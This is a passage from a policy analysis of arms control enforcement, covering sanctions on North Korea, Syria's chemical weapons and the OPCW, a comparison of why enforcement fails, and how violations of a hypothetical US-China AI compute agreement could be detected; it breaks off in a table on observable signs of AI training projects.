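The Security Council tightened its sanctions after each later nuclear test. The early measures targeted weapons, technology and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. China and Russia voted for all of these measures but blocked the complete oil embargo that the United States wanted.

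The sanctions and ship searches hampered North Korea's arms sales and cost it a great deal of foreign income, but they did not stop its weapons program. Ordinary North Koreans had no way to make Kim change course, and smuggling and trade with China kept his officials supplied. As with Iraq, outside governments lost the will to enforce the rules before the target gave in.

In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over its missile launches. Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and the United States and its allies reported that North Korea was supplying shells and missiles, in breach of an arms embargo that Russia had helped to pass. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated violations of the sanctions since 2009, and the panel closed at the end of April. Thirteen Security Council members had voted to keep it,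 and China had abstained.

Russia could not lift the sanctions by itself because, like those on Iraq, they have no expiry date. The panel was easier to remove because its mandate expired every year. The sanctions therefore remained in force, but the UN lost its main means of finding out who was breaking them. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but its reports lack the authority of a UN panel's, and Russia and China do not take part.

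### Weapons estimates and diplomacy in 2026

On August 19, 2026, Trump said that North Korea had 57 "very powerful" nuclear weapons. The next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was about 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). He later said the figure came from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). Hecker and Serbin had put the total at 30 to 50 in 2021. The higher numbers may reflect new production, different assumptions about how much material each bomb uses, or both.

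Trump also said in August that he would meet Kim later in the year. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, replied that the two leaders' relationship was still excellent but called American policies hostile (Mack, 2026, *Trump teases potential Kim Jong Un meeting later this year*). Trump went to China in November for the Shenzhen summit and came home without seeing Kim. Cole (2026) writes in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* that the United States still offers no concessions without full denuclearization. Edward Howell, a North Korea specialist quoted in the same article, expects Kim to talk only if Washington accepts his country as a nuclear state.

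Kim met Xi Jinping in Beijing on December 1. Three days later, Trump was asked about that meeting and said, "We'll be meeting. Yeah," without explaining whom he meant, according to Prokerala's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting North Korean leader* (2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that week that Trump was "not desperate" for a meeting but would take an opportunity if one arose.

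## Threatening force and deciding whether to use it: Syria since 2012

American presidents considered attacking North Korea's nuclear plants and decided that the risk of war was too great. Syria had no nuclear weapons and could do much less damage in return. In September 2013 the threat of American air strikes led its president, Bashar al-Assad, to join the CWC and hand over about 1,300 tons of chemicals. But Assad secretly kept some of his weapons, and by the following spring his forces were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns.

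### The red line

On August 20, 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he might use American forces to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama replied that the United States would have to reconsider its position if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He called this a "red line" and warned of "enormous consequences".

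Obama did not say how many weapons made "a whole bunch" or what the consequences would be. The vagueness left him free to choose a response, but it also let Assad test him with small attacks. In June 2013, *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* announced that Syria had used chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin, on a small scale several times. American intelligence agencies estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising military aid to the rebels, which was much less than his warning had suggested.

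Syria had not joined the CWC, so it broke no treaty by owning chemical weapons. It did belong to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use in war but provides no inspectors or penalties. Obama was therefore enforcing the general ban on using chemical weapons, not a disarmament treaty.

### The attack on Ghouta

Early on August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* blamed Assad's forces with "high confidence" and put the death toll at 1,429, including at least 426 children. British intelligence said at least 350 people had died. French intelligence counted at least 281 bodies in videos, and Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, reported 355 deaths at three hospitals it supported. The lower figures were minimums or partial counts, so they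 do not contradict the American one, but the United States never explained how it reached such an exact number.

UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. Their mandate allowed them to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. They reached Ghouta on August 26 and reported on September 16 that they had "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying sarin had been used. Russia, Assad's main ally, blamed the rebels. Washington and Moscow had already agreed on what to do about Syria's chemical weapons before the inspectors reported.

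### From the threat to the agreement

| Date in 2013 | Decision |
|---|---|
| August 29 | The British House of Commons votes 285 to 272 against the government's motion on military action |
| August 31 | Obama announces that he has decided to strike but will first ask Congress to approve |
| September 4 | A Senate committee approves a limited use of force by 10 votes to 7 |
| September 9 | Russia proposes that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria welcomes the idea |
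| September 10 | Obama asks Congress to postpone its vote |
| September 14 | The United States and Russia agree on a disarmament plan in Geneva, and Syria joins the CWC |
| September 27 | The Security Council makes the plan binding in Resolution 2118 |

The British vote surprised both governments. The motion would not even have authorised an attack, since it promised a second vote after the UN inspectors reported. But many members remembered the faulty intelligence that had led Britain into the Iraq war ten years earlier.

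Obama was also wary of another war. In an interview on August 28, he said he had "no interest" in an open-ended conflict (Bellantoni, *President Argues Case for Action in Syria*, 2013). Two days later he told reporters he was considering only narrow military options (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia*, 2013). That evening he surprised his advisers by deciding to go to Congress. He believed he had the authority to strike without a vote, but he had lost the support of his closest ally, the Security Council would not authorise an attack, and most Americans opposed one.

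Congress was little more willing than the British Parliament to support a strike. By September 9 Obama seemed likely to lose in the House of Representatives. That day in London a reporter asked John Kerry, the US secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid a strike. Kerry said Assad could turn over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to do it. Within hours Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, had turned the remark into a proposal. The proposal was less accidental than it looked, because Obama and Putin had discussed the idea a few days before at a summit in St Petersburg.

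Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons even though the American threat was losing support in the United States. An uncertain threat was enough because he had much more to lose from a strike than from giving up the chemicals. He could not be sure that Obama would obey a vote in Congress against a strike, or that a small attack would stay small, and air strikes might have tipped the civil war toward the rebels. Syria had built up the arsenal under his father, Hafez al-Assad, mainly to deter Israel, and the younger Assad could fight the rebels without most of it. Russia also wanted to keep American bombers away from its ally.

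Under the Geneva plan, Syria had to declare all its chemical weapons within a week, let inspectors go anywhere, and finish destroying the weapons by the middle of 2014. Russia refused to authorise force in advance. Under Resolution 2118, the Security Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and military action, if Syria violated the terms. Any such measure would need a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

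### What the agreement removed and what it missed

The last of the declared chemicals left Syria by ship on June 23, 2014, several months late. A specialist crew neutralised about 600 tons of the most dangerous ones aboard an American vessel in the Mediterranean, and plants in four countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that Syria's 27 declared production facilities have also been destroyed. Inspectors had never before dismantled an arsenal in the middle of a civil war. If the chemicals had still been in Syria that summer, the Islamic State group might have seized some of them when it captured large parts of the country.

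The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start. Its experts have listed 26 issues with it since 2014, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions. Iraq's accounts had similar gaps in the 1990s, but those turned out to be mostly missing records of weapons it had destroyed, whereas Syria's government was hiding weapons. Inspectors could not have distinguished the two cases using the paperwork alone.

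Chlorine was a separate problem because the CWC allowed Syria to keep it for peaceful uses, such as purifying water, and banned it only as a weapon. From April 2014, government helicopters dropped barrels and cylinders of it on rebel-held towns. Chlorine is far less deadly than sarin, but it is heavier than air and sinks into the cellars where people shelter from bombs.

In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW with the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent. The United States, Britain and France then proposed sanctions on Syria, as the Council had promised in Resolution 2118. Russia and China vetoed the proposal in February 2017.

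### Khan Shaykhun, Douma and the strikes

On April 4, 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in northwestern Syria. Three days later the United States, now under President Donald Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. The joint investigation also blamed the Syrian government. It found that impurities in the sarin matched a chemical from the stockpile Syria had surrendered, so Syria had probably kept some of that chemical or made more the same way.

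Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation on October 24, 2017, two days before the investigators published this finding. In November it vetoed two more extensions, and the investigation closed.

On April 7, 2018, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later, American, British and French missiles hit three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons program. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the organisation's early work on Douma, and Russia used their objections to argue that somebody had staged the attack. A later OPCW investigation examined and rejected that claim, and concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town.

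Neither round of strikes did lasting damage to Assad's forces. Syrian aircraft were flying again from the base hit in 2017 within about a day, and the government was using chlorine again within a year. But chemical attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes. The United States has alleged only one more, with chlorine in May 2019. The 2018 strikes were larger and may have deterred Assad, but he was also winning the war by then and had less need of chemical weapons.

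### The OPCW names the perpetrators

After the joint investigation closed, CWC members looked for a way to assign blame without the Security Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. No member has a veto in the OPCW, so Russia could vote against the decision but not block it.

In April 2020 the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on Ltamenah, a town near Khan Shaykhun, over seven days in March 2017. That July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it had used, along with any others it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria completed none of these steps. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time the organisation had imposed such a penalty, according to Newsday.

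This penalty took four years to impose, and it was light because Assad's government lost its vote in a body that already regularly outvoted it. But the investigators interviewed witnesses and preserved samples while the evidence was fresh, and prosecutors may still be able to use what they collected.

### What inspectors have found since Assad's fall

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from "radicals". The strikes may also have destroyed evidence. Mohamad Katoub, the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, said the bombing had complicated the search for what was left, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

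The new government invited the inspectors in. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Executive Council welcomed the change after "more than 11 years of obstruction". Assad had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. Inspectors found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. They also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, so the new authorities did not fully control what they had inherited.

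War in the region forced the inspectors out in March 2026. They returned in April, and in May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets on the northern coast and in central Syria. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number at more than 70 and says the teams also recovered ingredients for sarin. Sampson (2026) reports in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* that some of the bombs were of the type that had hit Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun.

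The inspectors also found rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. At a Security Council meeting in June, Russia's delegate said the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and told its supporters to "cool their ardour". The discovery of such rockets in the old government's hidden stores makes it even harder to believe that rebels carried out the Ghouta attack, though Russia is right that the finds need careful checking.

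On July 9, 2026, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, citing the change of government and the country's cooperation (Taha (2026), *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Syria's state news agency reported that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Early in November an OPCW team found what looked like equipment for making or using chemical weapons, and on November 26 Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

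Even with a willing government, Syria may never produce a completely accurate declaration of its chemical weapons; Katoub told *Arms Control Today* that he does not expect one. Nobody can yet say what share of the arsenal Assad kept. It may have been small compared with the 1,300 tons he gave up, but it was enough for the attacks of 2017.

### Did backing away encourage other adversaries?

Obama's critics say that he damaged American credibility far beyond Syria. Leon Panetta, his defence secretary at the time of the warning, later wrote that failing to act on it had sent the world the wrong message. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine less than six months after the Geneva agreement, and many critics saw a connection. Obama had argued in September 2013 that "My credibility is not on the line," because the world had drawn the line by banning chemical weapons (quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Two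 Red Lines*, 2013). Few foreign governments can have accepted that distinction, since Obama had given the warning himself.

Scholars disagree about how much a state's past behaviour affects whether others believe its threats. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in the crises before the Second World War and the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba judged threats mostly by whether the opponent had the power to carry them out and enough at stake to do so. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, for example, let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet American officials did not take his later threats less seriously.

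Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that a reputation for giving way harms a state before a crisis begins, when others decide whether to challenge it, so crises are the wrong place to look for the harm. Their statistical study of international disputes found that states that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges. They also point out that past actions help observers judge what a state cares about, so reputation and interests are hard to separate.

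The evidence for a link between Syria and Crimea is weak. Putin acted after protests had driven out a friendly Ukrainian president. Ukraine mattered far more to Russia than to the United States, so he did not need the Syrian episode to guess that Americans would not fight for Crimea. In a 2016 interview with *The Atlantic*, Obama noted that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and a president who was not seen as reluctant to use force. Iran, another adversary, agreed to limit its nuclear program in November 2013, though sanctions and a new Iranian president probably explain that better than events in Syria. Historians do not have the Russian records that might show what Putin concluded.

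The effect inside Syria is easier to see. Assad avoided another attack on the scale of Ghouta and turned to a weaker chemical that Obama had not clearly ruled out, and nobody bombed him for it. He learned from each unpunished attack both where the red line really lay and how little the United States wanted to fight in Syria, so this fits both theories.

### Would strikes have achieved more?

Obama's defenders argue that the threat accomplished more than the strikes could have. American planners would have targeted the units and equipment that delivered the weapons, because bombing the chemical depots could have released their contents over nearby towns. Strikes of that kind in 2017 and 2018 destroyed little of the arsenal, whereas the agreement removed 1,300 tons of it without any strikes. As in Iraq in 2002, a threat of force got inspectors into a country that had kept them out.

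Critics answer that the agreement rescued Assad. For most of a year the United States needed his cooperation to get the chemicals out, which made it awkward to demand that he step down. A heavier bombing campaign might have weakened him enough to change the course of the war. It might also have brought down his government while the whole stockpile was still in the country, with the Islamic State group nearby.

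Obama was right to take the deal. He made his worse mistake in 2014, when he did not renew the threat after the chlorine attacks began. He could have warned Assad that the United States would destroy the airfields the helicopters were using, a specific penalty that would not have put any chemical depot at risk. He had that chance until September 2015, when Russia sent its own aircraft and air defences to Syria and any American strike began to risk killing Russians.

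## Working out which causes the cases share

Assad's chlorine, Russia's cruise missile and North Korea's centrifuges have little in common as weapons, but the states trying to stop them ran into some of the same difficulties. Eight causes could explain why enforcement failed:

- Ambiguous evidence: the known facts also fit a lawful explanation.
- Evidence that cannot be shared: the enforcer has proof, but publishing it would expose its sources.
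- Unequal stakes: the violator gains more from violating than the enforcer gains from stopping it.
- Divided enforcers: the states that would have to act disagree about the violation or the response.
- A protector or a veto: a powerful state shields the violator, or the violator can itself block a collective decision.
- No credible reward: the violator doubts that compliance would end its punishment or bring the promised benefits.
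- Duress: the violator accepted the agreement under threat or heavy pressure.
- Delay: the response comes after the violator has gained something that nobody can easily take back.

| Cause | Soviet biological weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | Russia and the INF Treaty | Iraq | North Korea | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | Yes: dual-use plants | No: plain from photographs | At first: tests looked lawful | Yes: missing records | Partly: size of enrichment effort | Partly: chlorine has lawful uses |
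| Evidence that cannot be shared | Partly: a defector's account | No | Yes: flight data | Mostly no | Partly: enrichment intelligence | Mostly no |
| Unequal stakes | Yes | No: radar worth little | Yes | Yes, until 2002 | Yes | Yes, except in 2013 |
| Divided enforcers | No | Slightly: doubtful allies | Yes, until late 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protector or veto | Yes: Soviet veto | Veto, but no vote needed | Veto, but no vote needed | Partly: France and Russia | Yes: China, later Russia | Yes: Russia |
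| No credible reward | No: rewards came regardless | No: START at stake | Partly, until 2017 | Yes | Yes | No, in 2013 |
| Duress | No | No | No | Yes | Partly: Soviet condition | Yes: threat of strikes |
| Delay | Yes: program long established | No: radar unfinished | Yes: missile deployed | No: most weapons destroyed | Yes: bomb tested | Partly: weapons already used |

Many of these entries are judgement calls, and adding them up would be misleading because some causes produce others. In the INF dispute, American secrecy about the evidence helped keep the allies divided, and their division helped delay the response, so three of the eight causes were connected.

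### The National Institute's ranking and the Versailles case

The National Institute for Public Policy made the most systematic comparison. It asked the same 12 questions about Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, North Korea and Germany after the First World War. The questions covered the violator's government and motives, how it came to accept the agreement, how easily it could hide what it was doing, and how the enforcers responded. The institute concluded that differences in stakes and resolve "may be the most critical determinants of noncompliance".

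In the German case, the Allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles without Germany and presented it for signature in 1919. It cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country. But the Allies also asked for a German liaison committee, and the German army put a fierce opponent of the treaty in charge of it. The committee delayed visits and usually gave advance warning of surprise inspections. Krupp, the arms manufacturer, designed tanks it called "tractors" and moved some of the work to Sweden. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base in the Soviet Union.

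Joint British and French threats to occupy German territory worked in 1920 and 1921, but the two countries rarely agreed for long. France wanted every clause enforced, while many in Britain thought the treaty too harsh and worried more about Communism than about the German army. By 1925 France was also tiring of enforcement. The inspectors had reported in December 1924 that Germany had rebuilt its banned general staff and kept excess equipment, but the Allies still left the northern Rhineland in January 1926 and disbanded the inspectorate a year later. Shortly before the inspectorate closed, Philipp Scheidemann, a former German head of government, described the violations in parliament, including the secret work with the Soviet Union, but the Allies did nothing in response.

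Hitler openly renounced the limits in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's.

Versailles supports the institute's view that stakes matter, but it also shows that they change. In the early 1920s France had at least as much at stake as Germany, and Germany cheated anyway, because France would not act for long without Britain. The institute also infers stakes partly from the outcome, a method that will always make the losing side seem to have cared less. For example, it says American resolve over Krasnoyarsk outlasted Soviet resolve, which anyone could have concluded from the fact that the Soviet Union gave in.

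Evidence of how much a country had at stake is more convincing when it dates from before the outcome. In March 2017, while the INF Treaty was still in force, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the missiles Russia had deployed gave it no real advantage in Europe. This suggests that the United States had little at stake.

The institute also argues that governments are more likely to violate agreements that others forced on them. Germany and Iraq fit this pattern. But the Soviet Union willingly joined the BWC and the ABM Treaty and broke both. West Germany and Japan accepted the disarmament the victors imposed in 1945, which the institute attributes to their complete defeat. Duress may make a violation more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

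### Which causes were absent at Krasnoyarsk

If enforcement worked at Krasnoyarsk, the causes of failure in the other cases are probably among those absent there. But nearly all of them were absent, so this one success can't show which mattered. The evidence was clear and public, the radar was unfinished and worth little, and Gorbachev wanted the START treaty that Washington was withholding.

Comparing the cases rules out some simple explanations. The Soviet veto did not protect the radar, because the ABM Treaty had only two parties, and Russia's veto cannot explain the INF failure for the same reason. The ABM Treaty also had no inspectors, while Germany and Iraq both faced inspectors with the right to go anywhere, so inspection rights are neither necessary for enforcement to succeed nor enough to guarantee it.

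A narrower comparison of two Soviet violations is more useful. In 1989 and 1990 the same Soviet leadership, facing the same American president, gave up the radar but kept the biological weapons program. Gorbachev's reforms, the veto and duress cannot explain why the results differed. Visibility can, because satellites could reveal the radar but not the biological program. Washington also accused Moscow publicly over the radar but only privately over the biological program, and it made START depend on giving up the radar but made nothing depend on closing the biological program.

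This comparison isn't perfect either, since the Soviet military probably also had more at stake in a huge working weapons program than in an unfinished radar. But it leaves fewer possible explanations than comparing, say, Gorbachev with Saddam Hussein.

Comparing one country's behavior at different times helps in a similar way, because the violator stays the same. Germany disarmed faster when Britain and France threatened occupation. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 when an invasion looked likely. Assad gave up most of his chemicals when he expected air strikes, then used chlorine when he no longer expected them. The National Institute for Public Policy concludes that the threat of military action may be the most effective way to make such governments comply. But that conclusion is based on cases where the violator was much weaker than its enforcers. Nobody considered threatening to bomb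 the Soviet Union for building a prohibited radar, and threats against North Korea became less believable once it had a nuclear weapon.

### How typical the failures are

Studies of famous violations start with agreements that somebody broke, so they cannot show how often the same conditions exist without a violation. Every BWC member with a vaccine industry could hide some weapons work inside it, but few are suspected of doing so. Ambiguous evidence therefore explains how a violator avoids punishment better than it explains why a state cheats.

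The institute admits that its sample may be skewed but says that agreements nobody has violated "are rare indeed". Revill and colleagues hold that outright violations are rare. Both can be right, because the institute is counting agreements and Revill and colleagues are counting violations. If one of the NPT's roughly 190 members builds a bomb, the treaty belongs on a list of violated agreements, although nearly all its members have complied.

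Successful agreements would make a useful comparison group. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, names several. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty eliminated thousands of deployed weapons, and the CFE Treaty eliminated more than 80,000 pieces of military equipment. But an agreement may look successful only because a violation has not yet been made public. By the American account, Russia was already developing the 9M729 missile in secret when the report praised the INF Treaty in 2007.

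*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey that covers what treaties provide rather than how states behave. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the strictest level, an independent body checks what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only consult one another. The fourth level, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight. The survey found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

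These figures come from a two-day research event at Uppsala University. Tefera and colleagues write in a heading that 40 percent of "all regulated weapons" lack oversight, but they counted agreements rather than weapons, so a minor regional accord counts as much as the NPT. They also did not record which agreements states later broke, so the survey shows that weak oversight is common but not that it causes violations.

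The size of a breach and the identity of the violator also affect the response. Small breaches of the NPT, the BWC and the CWC have usually led to consultation and technical help, even where the treaty allows harsher measures. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, both in small amounts. Its board did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, although it had referred North Korea in 1993 over a quantity of plutonium that may also have been small.

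South Korea's alliance with the United States probably helped it. But South Korea had also itself disclosed the work, while North Korea was keeping inspectors out, so favouritism is not the only explanation. The five veto-holding powers are more clearly privileged, since the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on any of them for breaking an arms control treaty.

### The deterrence that the failures conceal

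Studying only known violations can also make penalties look less effective than they are. Suppose 50 governments are tempted to build a nuclear weapon, and the threat of sanctions deters 40 of them. The other 10 go ahead, and sanctions make one of them stop. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy had worked on 41 of the 50 governments.

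Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. States that depend on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose from sanctions, so the states that still tried to develop weapons were mostly isolated. The evidence combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan, two dependent allies that gave up weapons work.

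This affects how much can be concluded from the institute's ranking. If the threat of sanctions discourages governments with weak motives, nearly every known violator will have had strong ones. Unequal stakes would then appear in almost any set of failures. They may still be an important cause, but their frequency among violators does not show how often strongly motivated states comply.

Specialists who reviewed Miller's later book on the subject largely accepted the argument. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, Matthew Fuhrmann read the book as implying that without American policy there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today. Julia Macdonald noted that countries exporting nuclear technology had tightened their export rules in the same years, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. Andrew Coe thought the book neglected the Soviet Union, which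 worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If Coe is right, American threats worked partly because a government that wanted the bomb could not expect Moscow to protect it.

The effect of the NPT itself is even harder to measure. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, cites 13 quantitative studies with varying results and discusses whether statistics can settle the question. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no influence.

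Supporters of the treaty point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. That is a good record, though Iraq was trying to produce them while subject to the treaty when the 1991 war began.

None of this research reveals much about how to deter a great power. Miller attributes deterrence to a state's dependence on the United States, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia was dependent in that way.

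### The enforcers' own breaches

Enforcers also break agreements, or keep them selectively. In *The American Problem*, Mian (2003) argues that any system for judging compliance should be tested on the most powerful state in it. The essay opens with an old story in which a pirate captured by Alexander the Great complains that he is called a thief because he has one small ship, while Alexander is called an emperor because he has a navy.

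Mian, a researcher at Princeton University, accuses the United States of abandoning the ABM Treaty, neglecting its duty under the NPT to pursue nuclear disarmament, and ratifying the CWC on the condition that it could refuse inspections. Mian also compares American policy toward Israel, Iraq, North Korea, India and Pakistan, and concludes that Washington responded according to its interests in each region, not how serious each country's actions were. Mian calls this "an American standard" instead of a double standard.

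Some of these charges are stronger than others. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, so the American withdrawal was lawful. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons, although unequal treatment makes it harder to present nonproliferation as a general rule. The complaint about the CWC is harder to answer, because the deputy head of the OPCW said that the American conditions appeared to contradict the treaty.

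The United States also missed the CWC's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying its chemical weapons, and did not finish until July 2023. Russia missed it too. The other members let both countries continue the work under closer reporting. This was sensible, since penalties would not have sped up the work, but the members might have been less patient with a smaller country. Nuclear disarmament promises caused more resentment. GCSP records complaints at the 2005 NPT conference that the nuclear powers had not carried out steps they agreed to in 2000.

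American breaches do not appear to have caused the major violations. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program while the United States was destroying its own, and Saddam Hussein had reasons to want a bomb apart from American hypocrisy. The breaches did more damage later, when Washington needed support. They gave violators a countercharge, as the "broad" interpretation of the ABM Treaty did for Moscow, and gave hesitant governments a reason to stay out of the dispute.

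Breaking a promise of relief is more serious, because it weakens the target's reason to comply. CNAS, a Washington research group, argued in 2019 that the United States has punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programs. The North Korean and Libyan examples are weaker, since North Korea was secretly buying enrichment equipment during the freeze and NATO intervened in Libya because of a civil war. Iran is the clearest case. In 2018 the United States left a three-year-old agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program and restored US sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

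## Would a violation of an AI agreement be detected and proved?

No binding international agreement limits AI development, so nobody has had to catch a state breaking one. The United States and China have agreed only to discuss AI's dangers and warn each other of serious incidents. A hypothetical agreement between them can still be tested against the earlier cases, starting with two of the causes of failure: ambiguous evidence and evidence the enforcer cannot share.

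### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did promise to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

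Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the questions for the November US-China talks on AI in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They included which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. The last question is about enforcement, though it concerns accident warnings rather than limits on development. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

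Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published any results from a November session. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

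Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check because, from outside, an officer who approves every machine recommendation without thinking looks the same as one who considers each carefully.

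### The reference agreement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a more demanding agreement between the United States and China, which can serve as a reference agreement. Understanding it requires knowing roughly how developers make an AI model. They pass huge amounts of data through the model on specialised chips and adjust the numbers inside it until its answers improve. This computation is called a training run, and the number of operations it takes is its compute. The finished numbers are the model weights, which can be copied like any file.

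Under the reference agreement, each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips and could ask for access to a site if the two didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

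The agreement lets a country train as large a model as it likes if it declares the run, so the benefit to the other side is warning. Daley thinks both governments might want this if neither expected a short lead in AI to become permanent. A government that did expect a permanent lead would have a strong reason to hide its work.

To prove a violation, the secretariat would have to show that the chips were used to train a model, not to answer users' questions, that the operations exceeded the threshold, and that they belonged to a single run. Similarly, the United States had to show that two tests that each looked lawful had used the same missile, the 9M729.

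### What outsiders can see

Large AI projects need buildings, electricity, cooling and thousands of chips, most of which leave traces. The computation itself leaves few.

| Part of the project | What outsiders can observe | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and power supply | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines, by satellite | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Chip purchases | Sales and customs records, if the seller keeps and shares them | Iraq's imports of missile parts |
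| A run in progress | Heavy power use for weeks or months | A missile test |
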